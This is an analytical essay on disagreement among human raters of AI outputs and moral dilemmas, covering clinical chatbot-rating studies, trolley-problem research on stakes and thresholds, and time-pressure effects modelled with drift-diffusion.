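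The harm ratings are also hard to interpret. According to the methods section, 5 was the best score on every quality, but in the results a high harm score means more harm. One psychiatrist gave the replies an average of 4.73 for severity, which would mean the psychiatrist saw them as either nearly harmless or gravely dangerous. This inconsistency does not affect the spread of the ratings, but it does affect the researchers' argument that this psychiatrist, who was strict about boundaries and empathy, was also the most worried about harm.

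The other study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), found much more agreement. It checked whether clinicians agree when they use VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Spring Health, the company behind the test, funded the study and employed the clinicians. All the authors were employees and shareholders of the company, so they had a financial interest in showing the test was reliable.

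Language models played the users in 90 conversations, working from ten profiles with suicide risk ranging from none to immediate. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human help. Their answers on a form determined one of four ratings for each aspect: best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.77.

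The figures 0.269 and 0.77 are different statistics, so they can't be compared directly. Jafari and colleagues also calculated alpha for all their ratings, and it was 0.147, which is even further from 0.77.

| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Material** | 360 single replies to invented messages about many conditions | 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns, all testing for suicide risk |
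| **Raters** | Three psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks | Six psychologists, counsellors and therapists at one company, three per conversation |
| **Form** | Eight qualities, each scored from 1 to 5 | 30 items that determine one of four ratings on five aspects |
| **Preparation** | One 90-minute session | Training, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
| **Krippendorff's alpha** | 0.147 | 0.77 |

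In Bentley and colleagues' study, all three clinicians gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases, where a case is one aspect of one conversation. Pairs of clinicians differed in 17% of comparisons. In the most common disagreement, which was also the most serious, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm". This happened in about one comparison in 21. The rating form makes such disagreements more likely because the worst answer on any item determines the rating for that aspect. If one clinician thinks the chatbot failed to give a crisis resource and another thinks none was needed, their ratings can be at opposite extremes.

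Bentley and colleagues found that agreement between the clinicians' majority rating and a language model's rating of the same conversations was higher for users at imminent risk than for users at lower risk. This fits the idea that agreement rises again when the stakes are very high. But the groups were small, and agreement was also higher when users were open about their suicidal thoughts, so the gravest cases may simply have been the most obvious. The study did not break down agreement among the clinicians themselves by risk, so it does not show whether they agreed more or less as the risk to the user rose.

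### Why one group agreed and the other did not

Both studies involved matters of life and death, so high stakes alone cannot explain why the psychiatrists agreed so little. The studies differed in so many other ways that no single explanation is certain, but some can be checked against the published figures.

The number of cases can be ruled out as an explanation for the difference in agreement, because the 95% confidence interval for alpha ran from 0.130 to 0.166 in one study and from 0.71 to 0.82 in the other. The number of raters is a bigger concern, since one unusual person in a panel of three has a large effect. One of the psychiatrists gave 92% of the replies a 2 for boundaries. Replacing that psychiatrist might have raised agreement considerably, and Jafari and colleagues call for other panels to repeat the work.

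Bentley and colleagues' clinicians used all four ratings often: 34% suboptimal, 31% best practice, 24% high potential for harm and 12% not relevant. For the same rate of disagreement, alpha is higher when ratings are more varied. If the clinicians had disagreed in the same 17% of comparisons but put 88% of their ratings in one category and 4% in each of the others, alpha would have been about 0.23, not far above the psychiatrists' 0.147. The clinicians' ratings varied partly because the study included users at no risk and chatbots of different generations. The psychiatrists' average ratings, by contrast, were all between 3.6 and 4.2 out of 5, which suggests that they found most replies fairly good.

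Agreement can also be lower when researchers choose harder cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa, another coefficient that corrects for chance, of 0.55 for human ratings of harmful prompts. It attributes this to the researchers' deliberate choice of borderline prompts, which they sampled from those that a strong safety filter had got wrong.

How much raters agree may also depend on their backgrounds. Jafari and colleagues chose three psychiatrists who differed in specialty, theoretical outlook and the patients they treated. In interviews afterwards, one put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether a reply would lead someone to seek help, and the third stressed the user's culture. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians all worked for the same employer, and the researchers acknowledge that its culture and risk policies may have raised their agreement. Aroyo and colleagues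 report much more disagreement when the raters are diverse.

A shared employer probably doesn't fully explain the clinicians' agreement, however. Bentley and colleagues gave the same form to four language models from three companies, and each agreed with the clinicians' majority rating about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another, with alphas from 0.77 to 0.82. Adding one of the models to the panel hardly changed its alpha, which was 0.76. The models lacked the clinicians' shared work and training at Spring Health, but they had the same form and whatever they had learned about clinical practice from their training data.

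The clearest sign that the form matters is how the two studies handled the same question, whether a chatbot should remind users that it is an AI. The strictest and most lenient psychiatrists had disagreed on this question. On the VERA-MH form, a missing reminder is already classed as suboptimal but with low potential for harm, so clinicians only need to check whether the reminder is there.

The psychiatrists also had a written description for every score, but scoring empathy or boundaries takes more judgment than answering whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The psychiatrists also seem to have relied on overall impressions. Their scores for the severity and likelihood of potential harm had a correlation of 0.914, even though a severe harm can be unlikely.

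Breaking a judgment into smaller questions does not guarantee agreement. Raters of the smaller DICES set answered 16 questions about each conversation and still disagreed a great deal. Many of those questions, such as whether a reply shows unfair bias, require the same kind of judgment as the overall verdict. A form probably helps most when its questions are about things raters can observe.

The range of cases and the type of rating form seem the most likely explanations for the gap between the two clinical studies. The raters' backgrounds probably contributed too, but the stakes were too similar to explain it. Nobody has tested these explanations properly, since neither study gave the same raters the same cases with both kinds of form.

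### Agreeing on a rubric's use and agreeing with the rubric

Clinicians who followed the VERA-MH rubric mostly gave the same ratings (alpha = 0.77), but they could have applied it consistently while disagreeing with it. Bentley and colleagues note that there are no universal guidelines yet for how a chatbot must respond to suicide risk. Their team therefore drew on research, clinical guidelines, advice from professional bodies, and comments from outside experts and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts, which is a reasonable way to write a rubric.

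One of the psychiatrists interviewed warned that a safe reply can be so cold or generic that the person closes the chat and does not try again. A rater who shares that view might object to a rule that marks a chatbot down for leaving out a reminder that it is an AI. Under VERA-MH, they would still have to record the missing reminder, and the agreement figures would not reflect their objection.

A rubric for the pump agent could work the same way. Raters could check the hospital's logs to see whether the agent paged the clinician, how long it waited and whether it had permission to stop the pump. They would probably agree on all three, as much in the high-stakes version as in the low-stakes one. If any unauthorised action counted as a serious failure under the rubric, even raters who thought the agent had saved the patient's life would rate stopping the pump as a serious failure. To find out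 whether people disagree more as the stakes rise, a researcher would have to ask them what the agent should have done.

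## How higher stakes divide or unite people in moral dilemmas

Moral psychologists asked people what someone should do in a life-or-death situation long before AI agents existed. Their usual tool is the *sacrificial dilemma*, a story in which the only way to save several people is to harm someone else. Researchers can raise the stakes by increasing the number of people saved while keeping the harmful act the same. A paper that reports only the share of people who accept the act still provides enough information to calculate pairwise disagreement, the chance that two randomly chosen people give different answers.

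### A rule against a number

In the best-known dilemmas, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the switch version, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. In both versions, saving more lives means breaking a rule against harming an innocent person. *Consequentialists* judge acts only by their results, so they consider both acts right. *Deontologists* believe some acts are wrong even when they produce better results, and pushing the stranger is a standard example.

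The kind of act can strongly affect people's judgments even when the stakes stay the same. In the survey for *Men, women…who cares?*, 79.5% of 10,802 participants would flip the switch to save five people, but only 15.5% would push the man to save the same number. Pairwise disagreement is 0.33 for the switch and 0.26 for the footbridge, so people mostly agree about each case, but the majority answer differs. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) also found a common pattern across three such dilemmas, though its strength varied a good deal between countries.

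### Threshold deontology

Someone who rejects pushing the stranger to save five people might accept it to save a city. An *absolutist* deontologist would still refuse, while a *threshold* deontologist thinks the rule against killing holds only until enough is at stake. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, credit the threshold view to the legal philosopher Michael Moore (1997). Philosophers who hold it usually set the threshold very high. Robert Nozick wrote of "catastrophic moral horror" and Michael Walzer of "supreme emergency".

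Critics object that any threshold is arbitrary. If it is 100 lives, the killing is forbidden when 99 people are in danger and allowed when 100 are, yet nothing about the hundredth person explains the change. A defender can reply that the boundary is blurred, like the one between a few grains of sand and a heap, but that there are clear cases on either side. Charles Fried had a different answer, which Bartels (2008) quotes in *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*. Fried thought it fanatical to "do right even if the heavens will in fact fall", but denied that right and wrong are therefore a matter of degree. He argued that the usual moral categories stop applying in a catastrophe.

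People without a philosophical theory have the same difficulty. One self-driving car expert interviewed for *All things equal* found it easy to choose 1,000 lives over one, but then saw no strong rational reason to decide differently if the choice were between two lives and one.

The objection is less damaging if threshold deontology is only meant to describe how people think. It even gives a reason to expect disagreement, since people will probably put the threshold in different places if no argument settles where it lies.

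### A model of personal thresholds

Suppose everyone has a *personal threshold*, the number of lives that must be at stake before they accept killing one person. The median threshold is 100 lives, so half the population has a lower threshold and half a higher one. The thresholds follow a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve, so a threshold ten times higher than the median is as common as one ten times lower. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, about two thirds of people have thresholds between 10 and 1,000 lives.

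A person accepts the sacrifice if it saves at least as many people as their threshold. The table also shows a case where a fifth of the population would never accept it and the rest have the same thresholds as before. The disagreement figures come from the unrounded shares of people who accept.

| People saved | Accept, if everyone has a threshold | Pairwise disagreement | Accept, if a fifth never do | Pairwise disagreement |
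|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.17 | 8% | 0.14 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.50 | 40% | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 84% | 0.27 | 67% | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 0.04 | 78% | 0.34 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 | 80% | 0.32 |

When few lives are at stake, people agree that the killing is wrong. Disagreement grows as the number of lives reaches the point where some people, but not others, accept the killing, and shrinks once nearly everyone accepts it. If some people never accept it, disagreement still rises and then falls, but it levels off at 0.32 even as the number of lives keeps growing.

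Nobody's principles change in the table. As with other yes-or-no questions, whether higher stakes unite or divide people depends on how high the stakes were to begin with.

### Experiments that vary the number saved

In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment that comes close to directly testing whether higher stakes divide or unite people. Participants read about Harry, who could save people from a terrorist attack only through a plan that would kill others. They rated how confident they were that Harry should go ahead, from −5 (very confident that he should not) to 5 (very confident that he should). When the plan would kill 99 people to save 100, most were confident that he should not. They were about evenly split over killing one to save two, and most were confident that he should kill one to save 100.

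Opinion went from mostly against, through an even split, to mostly in favour, as the model predicts. However, each participant answered only one version, so the experiment could not show whether anyone would change their mind as the numbers improved. The even split at one life against two also suggests a median threshold of about two lives, far below both the model's 100 and the scale of a catastrophe.

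Bartels tested a smaller change with a wider range of stories. In the study, 71 undergraduates read 14 dilemmas in which harming one person would save either five others or nineteen. A third set of versions described the harm more vividly. The students answered on a four-step scale from no to yes, which Bartels converted to numbers between 0 and 1. The average rose from 0.45 with five others at risk to 0.54 with nineteen.

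Treating each average as the share who said yes gives a rough figure for disagreement. When the number of lives saved rose from five to nineteen, the average for the footbridge rose from 0.10 to 0.27, so disagreement rose from 0.18 to 0.39. In another dilemma, a submarine captain could shoot an injured crew member so that the remaining oxygen would last for everyone else. The average there rose from 0.49 to 0.68, so disagreement fell from 0.50 to 0.44. Across the 14 dilemmas, disagreement clearly rose in four, fell in eight and hardly changed in two. All four increases were in dilemmas where most participants had rejected the sacrifice when it would save only five. Average disagreement across all the dilemmas was 0.41 for five lives and 0.43 for nineteen, which on its own would suggest that stakes have almost no effect on disagreement.

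Only about 24 people read each version of a dilemma, so the change in any one dilemma is uncertain. The pattern also follows partly from the arithmetic of yes-or-no answers. The evidence for the model is that the average rose in 12 of the 14 dilemmas.

In *Efficient Kill–Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism*, Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014) tested a much larger increase, from five lives saved to 500. More participants accepted the killing when it would save 500, even when they were hurried or distracted. Ryazanov and colleagues object that in some of these stories the victim would have died anyway. The same is true of several of Bartels's dilemmas, including the submarine. People may find it easier to set aside a rule against killing when the victim is doomed, so these stories probably make thresholds look lower than they are. Trémolière and De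 Neys argue in *Methodological concerns in moral judgement research* that the severity of the harm matters as well as the number of victims.

### Disagreement that remains in a catastrophe

If Bartels's two averages for the footbridge are treated as shares of people, they fit a distribution of thresholds with a median of about 65 lives and a standard deviation of 0.9 powers of ten. If everyone had a threshold from that distribution, practically nobody would object to pushing the man to save billions.

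Nichols and Mallon tested almost exactly that case in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*. In their story, a virus would kill billions of people unless someone pushed the man. According to Bartels's summary, 68% of participants said pushing him would break a moral rule, but only 24% said it would be wrong, all things considered. So at least 44% must have thought that pushing him broke a rule but was not wrong, which is what a threshold deontologist would say.

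Because 24% still thought it wrong, pairwise disagreement was 0.36, compared with 0.26 for pushing the man to save five in the large survey. People may therefore be more divided when billions of lives are at stake than when five are. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies had different participants and one asked whether the act was wrong while the other asked whether participants would do it. Still, the result looks much more like the version of the model in which a fifth of people never accept the sacrifice than the one in which everyone eventually does.

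Some of the 24% may not be absolutists. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that participants told that an outcome is certain often don't believe it, and someone who doubts that a falling body could stop a virus has a good reason to say no. Others might have answered differently on another day, as some of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants did.

### Larger stakes on both sides

People can compare lives saved with lives lost by subtraction or by division. Killing 99 people to save 100 and killing one to save two both leave one more person alive, but Nelkin and colleagues' participants were much more opposed to killing the 99. The researchers then increased the numbers at a fixed ratio, from one killed and two saved to 10 and 20, and then to 100 and 200. The average answers were nearly identical. This makes some sense, since killing 100 to save 200 is like making the one-for-two trade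 a hundred times.

Higher stakes may not change how much people disagree, because they can increase the possible harm from both options. In the high-stakes versions of the pump example, either leaving the pump running or stopping it may kill the patient. Both possible harms are far greater than in the low-stakes versions, and if they grow by the same factor, a rater who judges by the ratio between them has no reason to change their answer. The personal-threshold model predicts a change in disagreement only when the benefit grows faster than the harm. However, Nelkin and colleagues compared averages, so they could have missed an increase in polarisation at 100 against 200.

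The agent's uncertainty may also affect how much people disagree. Nelkin and colleagues also asked whether someone should fire a rocket that would destroy a missile and save five people but might kill others. They varied the chance of killing people and the number at risk so that the expected number of deaths was always one. A 1% chance of killing 100 people, for instance, gives the same expected number of deaths as certainly killing one. Participants treated these risks as equivalent. But Ryazanov and colleagues found that when the rescue was uncertain, judgments departed from what the expected numbers would imply. The pump agent's rescue is also uncertain, because the infusion rate may not be an error. Raters might therefore give the possible benefit more or less weight than its probability warrants, and they would disagree more if that weight varied from rater to rater.

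### Protected values

Psychologists can look for absolutists more directly by asking people whether any benefit could justify an act. Those who answer that it is unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits" have what Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca call a *protected value*. Bartels describes an experiment in which opening a dam would kill two species of fish downstream but save 20 upstream. Some people with protected values said they would not cause the loss of even one species, even though the 20 upstream would then die out.

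In two further studies, Bartels asked how common such values are and how firmly people hold them. Of 48 undergraduates, 19% had a protected value about jobs, 52% about children and 56% about dolphins. The students then read about officials who either caused a harm to prevent a slightly greater one or refused to. One official approved a vaccine that would kill 480 children but save 600 from an epidemic. On a scale from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 8 (strongly approve), students with a protected value about children rated this decision 2.2 on average, and the others rated it 4.3. Across all seven policies, the two groups differed by an average of 1.1 points.

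About two months later, 32 of the students returned and saw both officials' decisions side by side. The ratings for approving the vaccine rose to 5.2 and 6.1, and the average gap across the seven policies fell to 0.3 points. Students who had said that no benefit could be great enough now mostly preferred the official who did the harm, even though the benefit was small.

Many people who say "never" therefore don't mean it literally. The share who hold out in the model may depend on how the question is asked, and a questionnaire about protected values would probably overstate it. Raters who compare two outputs for a reward model see the alternatives together, much as the returning students did, so they might disagree less than raters who score one action at a time. However, the studies were small, and the returning students had all seen the same dilemmas before.

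### Insensitivity to numbers

The personal-threshold model assumes that people notice and care how many lives are at stake, but they may not. In an experiment by Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich, people offered about as much money to save one panda as to save four when they saw photographs of the animals, but much more for four when dots represented them. Tan, Anderson and Basu discuss this result in *Is an eye truly for an eye?* and think that people pay less attention to quantity when they rely on their feelings.

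In their own first study, 210 Americans compared two people who had done the same thing to different extents, such as stealing 410 or 520 cans of food from a shop in a year. Others compared people who had donated the same numbers of cans. On a scale from 1 (equal) to 7 (much more), the difference in blame averaged 2.65 across three such stories, while the difference in praise averaged 3.33. So harm may be the area where people respond least to numbers. But someone could also reasonably think that a thief who takes 520 cans is hardly worse than one who takes 410.

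Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, report a response in sacrificial dilemmas that is very weak for such a large range. Four groups of 30 students read 15 dilemmas in versions where the number of people who would benefit ranged from fewer than four to hundreds or thousands. The average share who called the sacrifice acceptable was 35% for the smallest numbers, 45% for the two middle levels and 50% for the largest. (The abstract says that the number made no difference, but the results section reports a significant effect. The captions of two tables also seem to be swapped, and these figures follow the paper's description of its method.)

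The model can produce such a slow rise only if thresholds have a standard deviation of more than six powers of ten. Roughly one person in seven would then have a threshold higher than the population of the world. Averaging over 15 dilemmas explains some of the slow rise, because acceptance rises at different points in different stories. But a simpler account fits the figures just as well. Perhaps 35% of the students would have accepted the sacrifice for any of the numbers, 50% would have rejected it for all of them, and only 15% had a threshold in between. Disagreement would then hardly change with the stakes, and the disagreement figures calculated from Tassy and colleagues' averages rise only from 0.46 to 0.50.

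When a person's judgment stays the same as the number of lives at stake grows, it can be hard to tell whether they are following a principle or have overlooked the number. *Moral judgment reloaded* points out that the number of people saved is irrelevant to a purely deontological judgment. If some people respond to the numbers and others overlook them, the two groups may agree when five lives are at stake and disagree when 5,000 are, just as if the second group were absolutists. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing each person the small and large numbers together. Someone who had overlooked the difference might then change their answer, but an absolutist would not. People who collect ratings could remove disagreement that comes from inattention by asking a clearer question, but this would not remove disagreement that comes from principle.

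### Judgments on paper and real choices

Tassy and colleagues asked each student two questions about every dilemma, whether the act was acceptable and whether they would do it. More said they would do it (51%) than said it was acceptable (43%), so some were apparently willing to do what they thought unacceptable. People who rate AI actions are answering something closer to the acceptability question, because they are judging what another agent did.

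Both questions were hypothetical. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn and colleagues (2018) gave people a choice they believed was real. A machine was about to give five mice a painful electric shock, and participants could press a button to shock a single mouse in another cage instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Of those who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of a group who only imagined the situation. Pairwise disagreement was 0.27 for the real choice and 0.45 for the imagined one. Participants' answers to written dilemmas did not predict what they did when they faced the cages.

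Hypothetical questions may therefore exaggerate how divided people would be in a real emergency, but mice are a special case. *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, 2020) found across ten studies that people are more willing to sacrifice a few animals to save more animals than to do the same with humans. In Bostyn and colleagues' experiment, a majority accepted the harm even when it was hypothetical, so the extra 18 percentage points of acceptance in the real situation brought people closer to agreement. Only 15.5% of people say they would push the man off the footbridge. If a real emergency raised that share by the same 18 points, disagreement would increase from 0.26 to 0.45.

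## What hurrying the rater does to disagreement

With less time to take in a case, hurried raters might answer more erratically, which would increase disagreement, or fall back on a first reaction that most people share, which would reduce it. Experiments on hurried moral judgment show no consistent effect in either direction. Most of them looked for a change in the average judgment, so readers usually have to calculate the spread from the published figures. Hurry may also change why raters disagree without changing how much.

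### The predicted change in the average

Many of these experiments test *dual-process theory*, which Joshua Greene and colleagues proposed in 2001 to explain moral judgment. According to the theory, a fast, emotional process tends to produce the deontological answer to a sacrificial dilemma, and a slower, more effortful weighing of costs and benefits tends to produce the consequentialist answer. Someone who approves of pushing a man off a footbridge has to overcome an initial revulsion, which takes time, so hurried people should reject such acts more often. Hurry should matter less for acts at a distance, such as flipping a switch, because they cause less revulsion.

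Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, tested how time pressure affects moral judgments with 67 psychology students in Basel. The students had up to 35 seconds to read each of ten dilemmas before they saw the question. Half of them then had eight seconds to say whether the act was morally right, and took less than three seconds on average. The others had to wait three minutes before answering. In three dilemmas where someone uses direct force to kill one person as a means of saving others, hurried students answered "no" 52% of the time and the others 31%. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other seven dilemmas. In a second experiment, 80 students set their own pace, but the researchers told half of them to answer quickly and intuitively. The results for the same three dilemmas were almost identical to those of the first experiment, with 50% answering "no"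 in the quick group and 32% in the other.

*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) did not find this effect among 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Some participants had 35 seconds to read and answer each of four dilemmas, and the others had to wait at least 35 seconds before answering. Hurried participants gave the consequentialist answer 48.6% of the time and the others 45.3%. This difference was not significant, and its direction was the opposite of what the theory predicts. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* (Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura, 2022), 119 Japanese students judged a standard trolley dilemma. The share of consequentialist answers fell from 52.9% when they answered quickly to 43.7% when they deliberated and 37.0% after a group discussion.

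The studies may have hurried people in different ways. Suter and Hertwig's students had finished reading before the clock started, whereas Tinghög and colleagues' participants could save time by skimming the story. The theory may also be wrong about the order in which the two answers arise. Baron and Gürçay's (2015) meta-analysis of how long people take over moral judgments describes a rival *conflict model*, in which both answers compete from the start, so extra time does not systematically favour either. *Dual processes and moral conflict* gives this model some support. People who gave deontological answers were less confident when the other answer would have saved more lives, even while busy with a demanding second task. They had apparently noticed the consequentialist side of the dilemma without much time or effort.

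Even if dual-process theory were right about the average, the effect on disagreement would still depend on where opinion started, as it does when the stakes change. A shift towards "no" increases disagreement if most people would otherwise have said "yes", and reduces it if most would have said "no" anyway.

### Disagreement in individual dilemmas

Tinghög and colleagues published the share of participants who accepted the sacrifice in each dilemma, which is enough to calculate pairwise disagreement. They used the switch and footbridge dilemmas, as well as one in which a hospital watchman can divert poisonous fumes from a room with three patients to a room with one. In another, the people in an overloaded lifeboat can save themselves by throwing out an injured person who will die in any case.

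| Dilemma | Accept, hurried | Accept, delayed | Disagreement, hurried | Disagreement, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Average disagreement was slightly higher under time pressure, at 0.45 against 0.43, but the whole increase came from the footbridge dilemma. In the other three dilemmas, disagreement fell a little or hardly changed. The footbridge and the switch were the only two dilemmas in which time pressure significantly changed the share of people who accepted the sacrifice.

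No single effect of hurry seems to explain the results for all four dilemmas. If about 29% of hurried participants had run short of time and pressed a key at random, acceptance would have risen from 15% to 25% in the footbridge dilemma, as it did. But the same amount of guessing would have lowered acceptance from 59% to about 56% in the switch dilemma, where it rose to 66%. A tendency to press "yes" in a hurry fits the footbridge, switch and fumes dilemmas, but not the lifeboat, where acceptance fell.

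Suter and Hertwig's results show a similar mixture, if their averages over several dilemmas can be treated as shares of people. In the three dilemmas about killing by direct force, disagreement was 0.50 with the eight-second limit and 0.43 without it. It rose because most unhurried students had accepted these acts. In two dilemmas where the harm was only a side effect, disagreement was 0.33 with the limit and 0.38 without it, though that difference could easily be chance. Among Hashimoto and colleagues' students, disagreement was 0.50 for quick answers, 0.49 after deliberation and 0.47 after discussion.

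These experiments often use distraction instead of time pressure, since it also limits how much people can think, but the two can have different effects. Tinghög and colleagues tired or distracted another group of Swedish students, some of whom had to remember a seven-digit number while they answered. In the fumes dilemma, time pressure had slightly raised acceptance, but tiring or distracting the students lowered it from 80% to 69% and raised disagreement from 0.32 to 0.43.

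### Rating photographs in two seconds

*Effects of Expectation and Speed on Moral Decision-Making* (Ma, 2024) used a graded scale instead of yes-or-no questions. Students at Kyushu University used a joystick to rate photographs from −10 (very immoral) to +10 (very moral). The photographs included war scenes, accidents, landscapes and people interacting. A symbol before each photograph showed whether the student had a two-second limit.

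In Experiment 1, 30 students rated 160 photographs. The time limit cut their average response time from about 2.8 to 1.2 seconds but did not make their ratings more extreme overall. The average distance from zero was 5.4 without the limit and 5.5 with it. The standard deviation fell from 2.419 to 2.119, contrary to the idea that haste makes ratings less precise.

The standard deviation that fell measures how much one person's ratings vary from photograph to photograph, so the fall doesn't show that hurried raters agree more with each other. Ma calculated it for each student, across the photographs that student had rated, and then averaged the results. Suppose two students with plenty of time both rate one photograph 8 and another 2. They agree perfectly, and each student's standard deviation is 3. In a hurry, one rates the photographs 7 and 6 and the other rates them 3 and 2. Each student's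 standard deviation falls to 0.5, but they now differ by four points on both photographs.

Ma also ignored whether a rating was positive or negative when calculating these figures, so −6 and +6 counted the same. This makes it hard to interpret one result of Experiment 3, in which 36 other students rated 180 photographs, including morally neutral ones. Under the time limit, they rated neutral photographs further from zero. Disagreement about these photographs increased if some students moved towards "moral" and others towards "immoral", but it may not have if they all moved the same way.

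In Experiment 3, the standard deviations were again smaller with the time limit, but when Ma compared the three kinds of photograph separately, the difference was significant only for the moral ones. Ratings of moral photographs also moved closer to zero. Together with the more extreme ratings of neutral photographs, this suggests that hurried students used a narrower part of the scale and distinguished less between striking and unremarkable images. Missing answers may also have contributed, because students ran out of time on about 5% of the hurried photographs in both experiments, and these were probably among the hardest to judge.

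Each student saw each photograph only once, so the experiments can't separate stable differences from occasion noise, as Ma acknowledges. The photographs' average ratings were similar with and without the limit, correlating at 0.69 in Experiment 1 and 0.89 in Experiment 3. But averages over many students can stay the same even if individuals become more erratic, because their errors partly cancel.

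The thesis does help explain why quick ratings are often extreme. Students with no time limit answered faster on photographs that they rated far from zero. In Experiment 2, another 36 students also rated how easy each judgment was, and photographs with more extreme ratings were easier to judge (a correlation of 0.88). The students seem to have answered quickly because the case was clear. So if an AI developer finds that raters agree on the items they finish fastest, that is no evidence that a deadline would make them agree on the rest.

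### A model of hurried decisions

Psychologists often describe a choice between two options as *evidence accumulation*. A person considers reasons one at a time, and each moves them towards one option or the other until they have seen enough to decide. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* (Chen and Krajbich, 2018) uses the drift-diffusion model, the best-known version of this idea, to explain why hurrying can make some people more generous and others more selfish.

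The model can also describe a rater deciding whether the hospital's agent should stop the pump. It represents the balance of reasons as a number that moves up and down between 0 and an upper limit. The rater answers "stop" if the number reaches the upper limit first and "leave it running" if it reaches 0 first. Four quantities determine which answer is more likely.

- The *drift*, *v*, is the average direction and speed of movement. It is positive if the reasons, as this rater sees them, favour stopping the pump, and negative if they favour leaving it alone.
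- The *noise*, *s*, is how much the balance fluctuates on the way, for instance because different considerations come to mind on different days.
- The *threshold*, *a*, is the distance between 0 and the upper limit. A larger threshold means that the rater needs more evidence before deciding.
- The *starting point*, *z*, is where the balance stands before the rater considers the case. A rater with no initial leaning starts halfway, at *a*/2.

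The probability that the rater answers "stop" is

*P* = (1 − exp(−2*vz*/*s*²)) / (1 − exp(−2*va*/*s*²)).

Time pressure lowers the threshold, so the rater decides on less evidence. But according to the research that Chen and Krajbich cite, time pressure does not change the drift.

Suppose rater A tends to favour stopping the pump (*v* = 0.5) and rater B tends to oppose it just as strongly (*v* = −0.5), with *s* = 1 for both. Without a deadline, the threshold is 2. If both raters start halfway, at 1, A's chance of answering "stop" is (1 − exp(−1)) / (1 − exp(−2)), or 0.73, and B's is 0.27. A deadline cuts the threshold to 1 and the halfway point to 0.5. A's chance then falls to 0.62 and B's rises to 0.38. The raters' opinions differ as much as before, but more of their answers are now due to noise.

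The result is different if each rater starts closer to the answer they usually prefer. A might generally trust AI agents to act in emergencies, while B might think they should never act without permission. In the lower half of the table, each rater's starting point is shifted 0.3 towards their preferred answer. When the threshold is lower, that shift covers a larger part of the distance to it.

| | A answers "stop" | B answers "stop" | Gap | Share of variance from stable difference |
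|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral start, no deadline** | 73% | 27% | 0.46 | 21% |
| **Neutral start, hurried** | 62% | 38% | 0.24 | 6% |
| **Opposed starts, no deadline** | 84% | 16% | 0.68 | 47% |
| **Opposed starts, hurried** | 87% | 13% | 0.74 | 55% |

If half of a large pool of raters are like A and half are like B, the pool splits 50:50 in every row and pairwise disagreement is always 0.50. Only the mix of stable difference and occasion noise changes. The variance of a single yes-or-no answer from this pool is 0.25, and the part due to stable difference is the square of half the gap. Hurry reduces that part from 21% to 6% of the variance with neutral starts, but increases it from 47% to 55% with opposed starts.

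A developer who collects one hurried answer from each rater can't tell whether an even split means that the raters disagree about what an AI should be allowed to do or that they are mostly inconsistent. If they judged the case again, most raters would repeat their answers if the cause was disagreement, but many would change them if it was inconsistency.

The amount of disagreement can change when the pool is uneven. If three quarters of the raters are like A, a deadline lowers the share answering "stop" from 62% to 56% with neutral starts and raises it from 67% to 69% with opposed starts. Pairwise disagreement rises from 0.47 to 0.49 in the first case and falls from 0.44 to 0.43 in the second. These changes are very small, given that the threshold has been cut in half.

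Hurry has a much larger effect when all raters start out leaning toward the same answer. Suppose half of the raters are like A and half like B, but all of them start 0.3 closer to "leave it running", perhaps because interfering with medical equipment feels wrong. Without a deadline, 37% answer "stop". With a deadline, only 21% do, and pairwise disagreement falls from 0.47 to 0.33. The raters appear to agree more, but they disagree about the reasons as much as before. Dual-process theory predicts something close to this for acts that nearly everyone finds repellent at first.

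### Whether people start from the same side

Chen and Krajbich's evidence suggests that starting points differ from person to person. Their 102 participants, in the United States and Germany, each made 200 choices about dividing money with a stranger. In one choice, a participant could keep 95 and give the other person 18, or keep 85 and give 21. Participants had to make some choices within two seconds and wait ten seconds before making others. They could take as long as they liked on the rest.

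People who were generous when they had unlimited time became more generous under time pressure, and selfish people became more selfish, so the gap between them widened. Neither shift was highly significant (*p* = 0.024 and 0.041). But starting points estimated from choices made without a time limit predicted how people's behaviour would differ between the two-second and ten-second conditions. A model that gave each person their own starting point fitted 71 of the 102 participants better than one that started everyone halfway between the two options, even after a penalty for its extra complexity.

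Participants in this experiment faced the same kind of choice 200 times, which gave them many chances to form a habit. Chen and Krajbich suggest that people who keep making the same choice may shift their starting point towards it to save time. A rater who judges hundreds of AI actions in a row could do the same. A rater who sees a few very different cases would have less chance to form such a habit, but might still start with a general opinion about AI.

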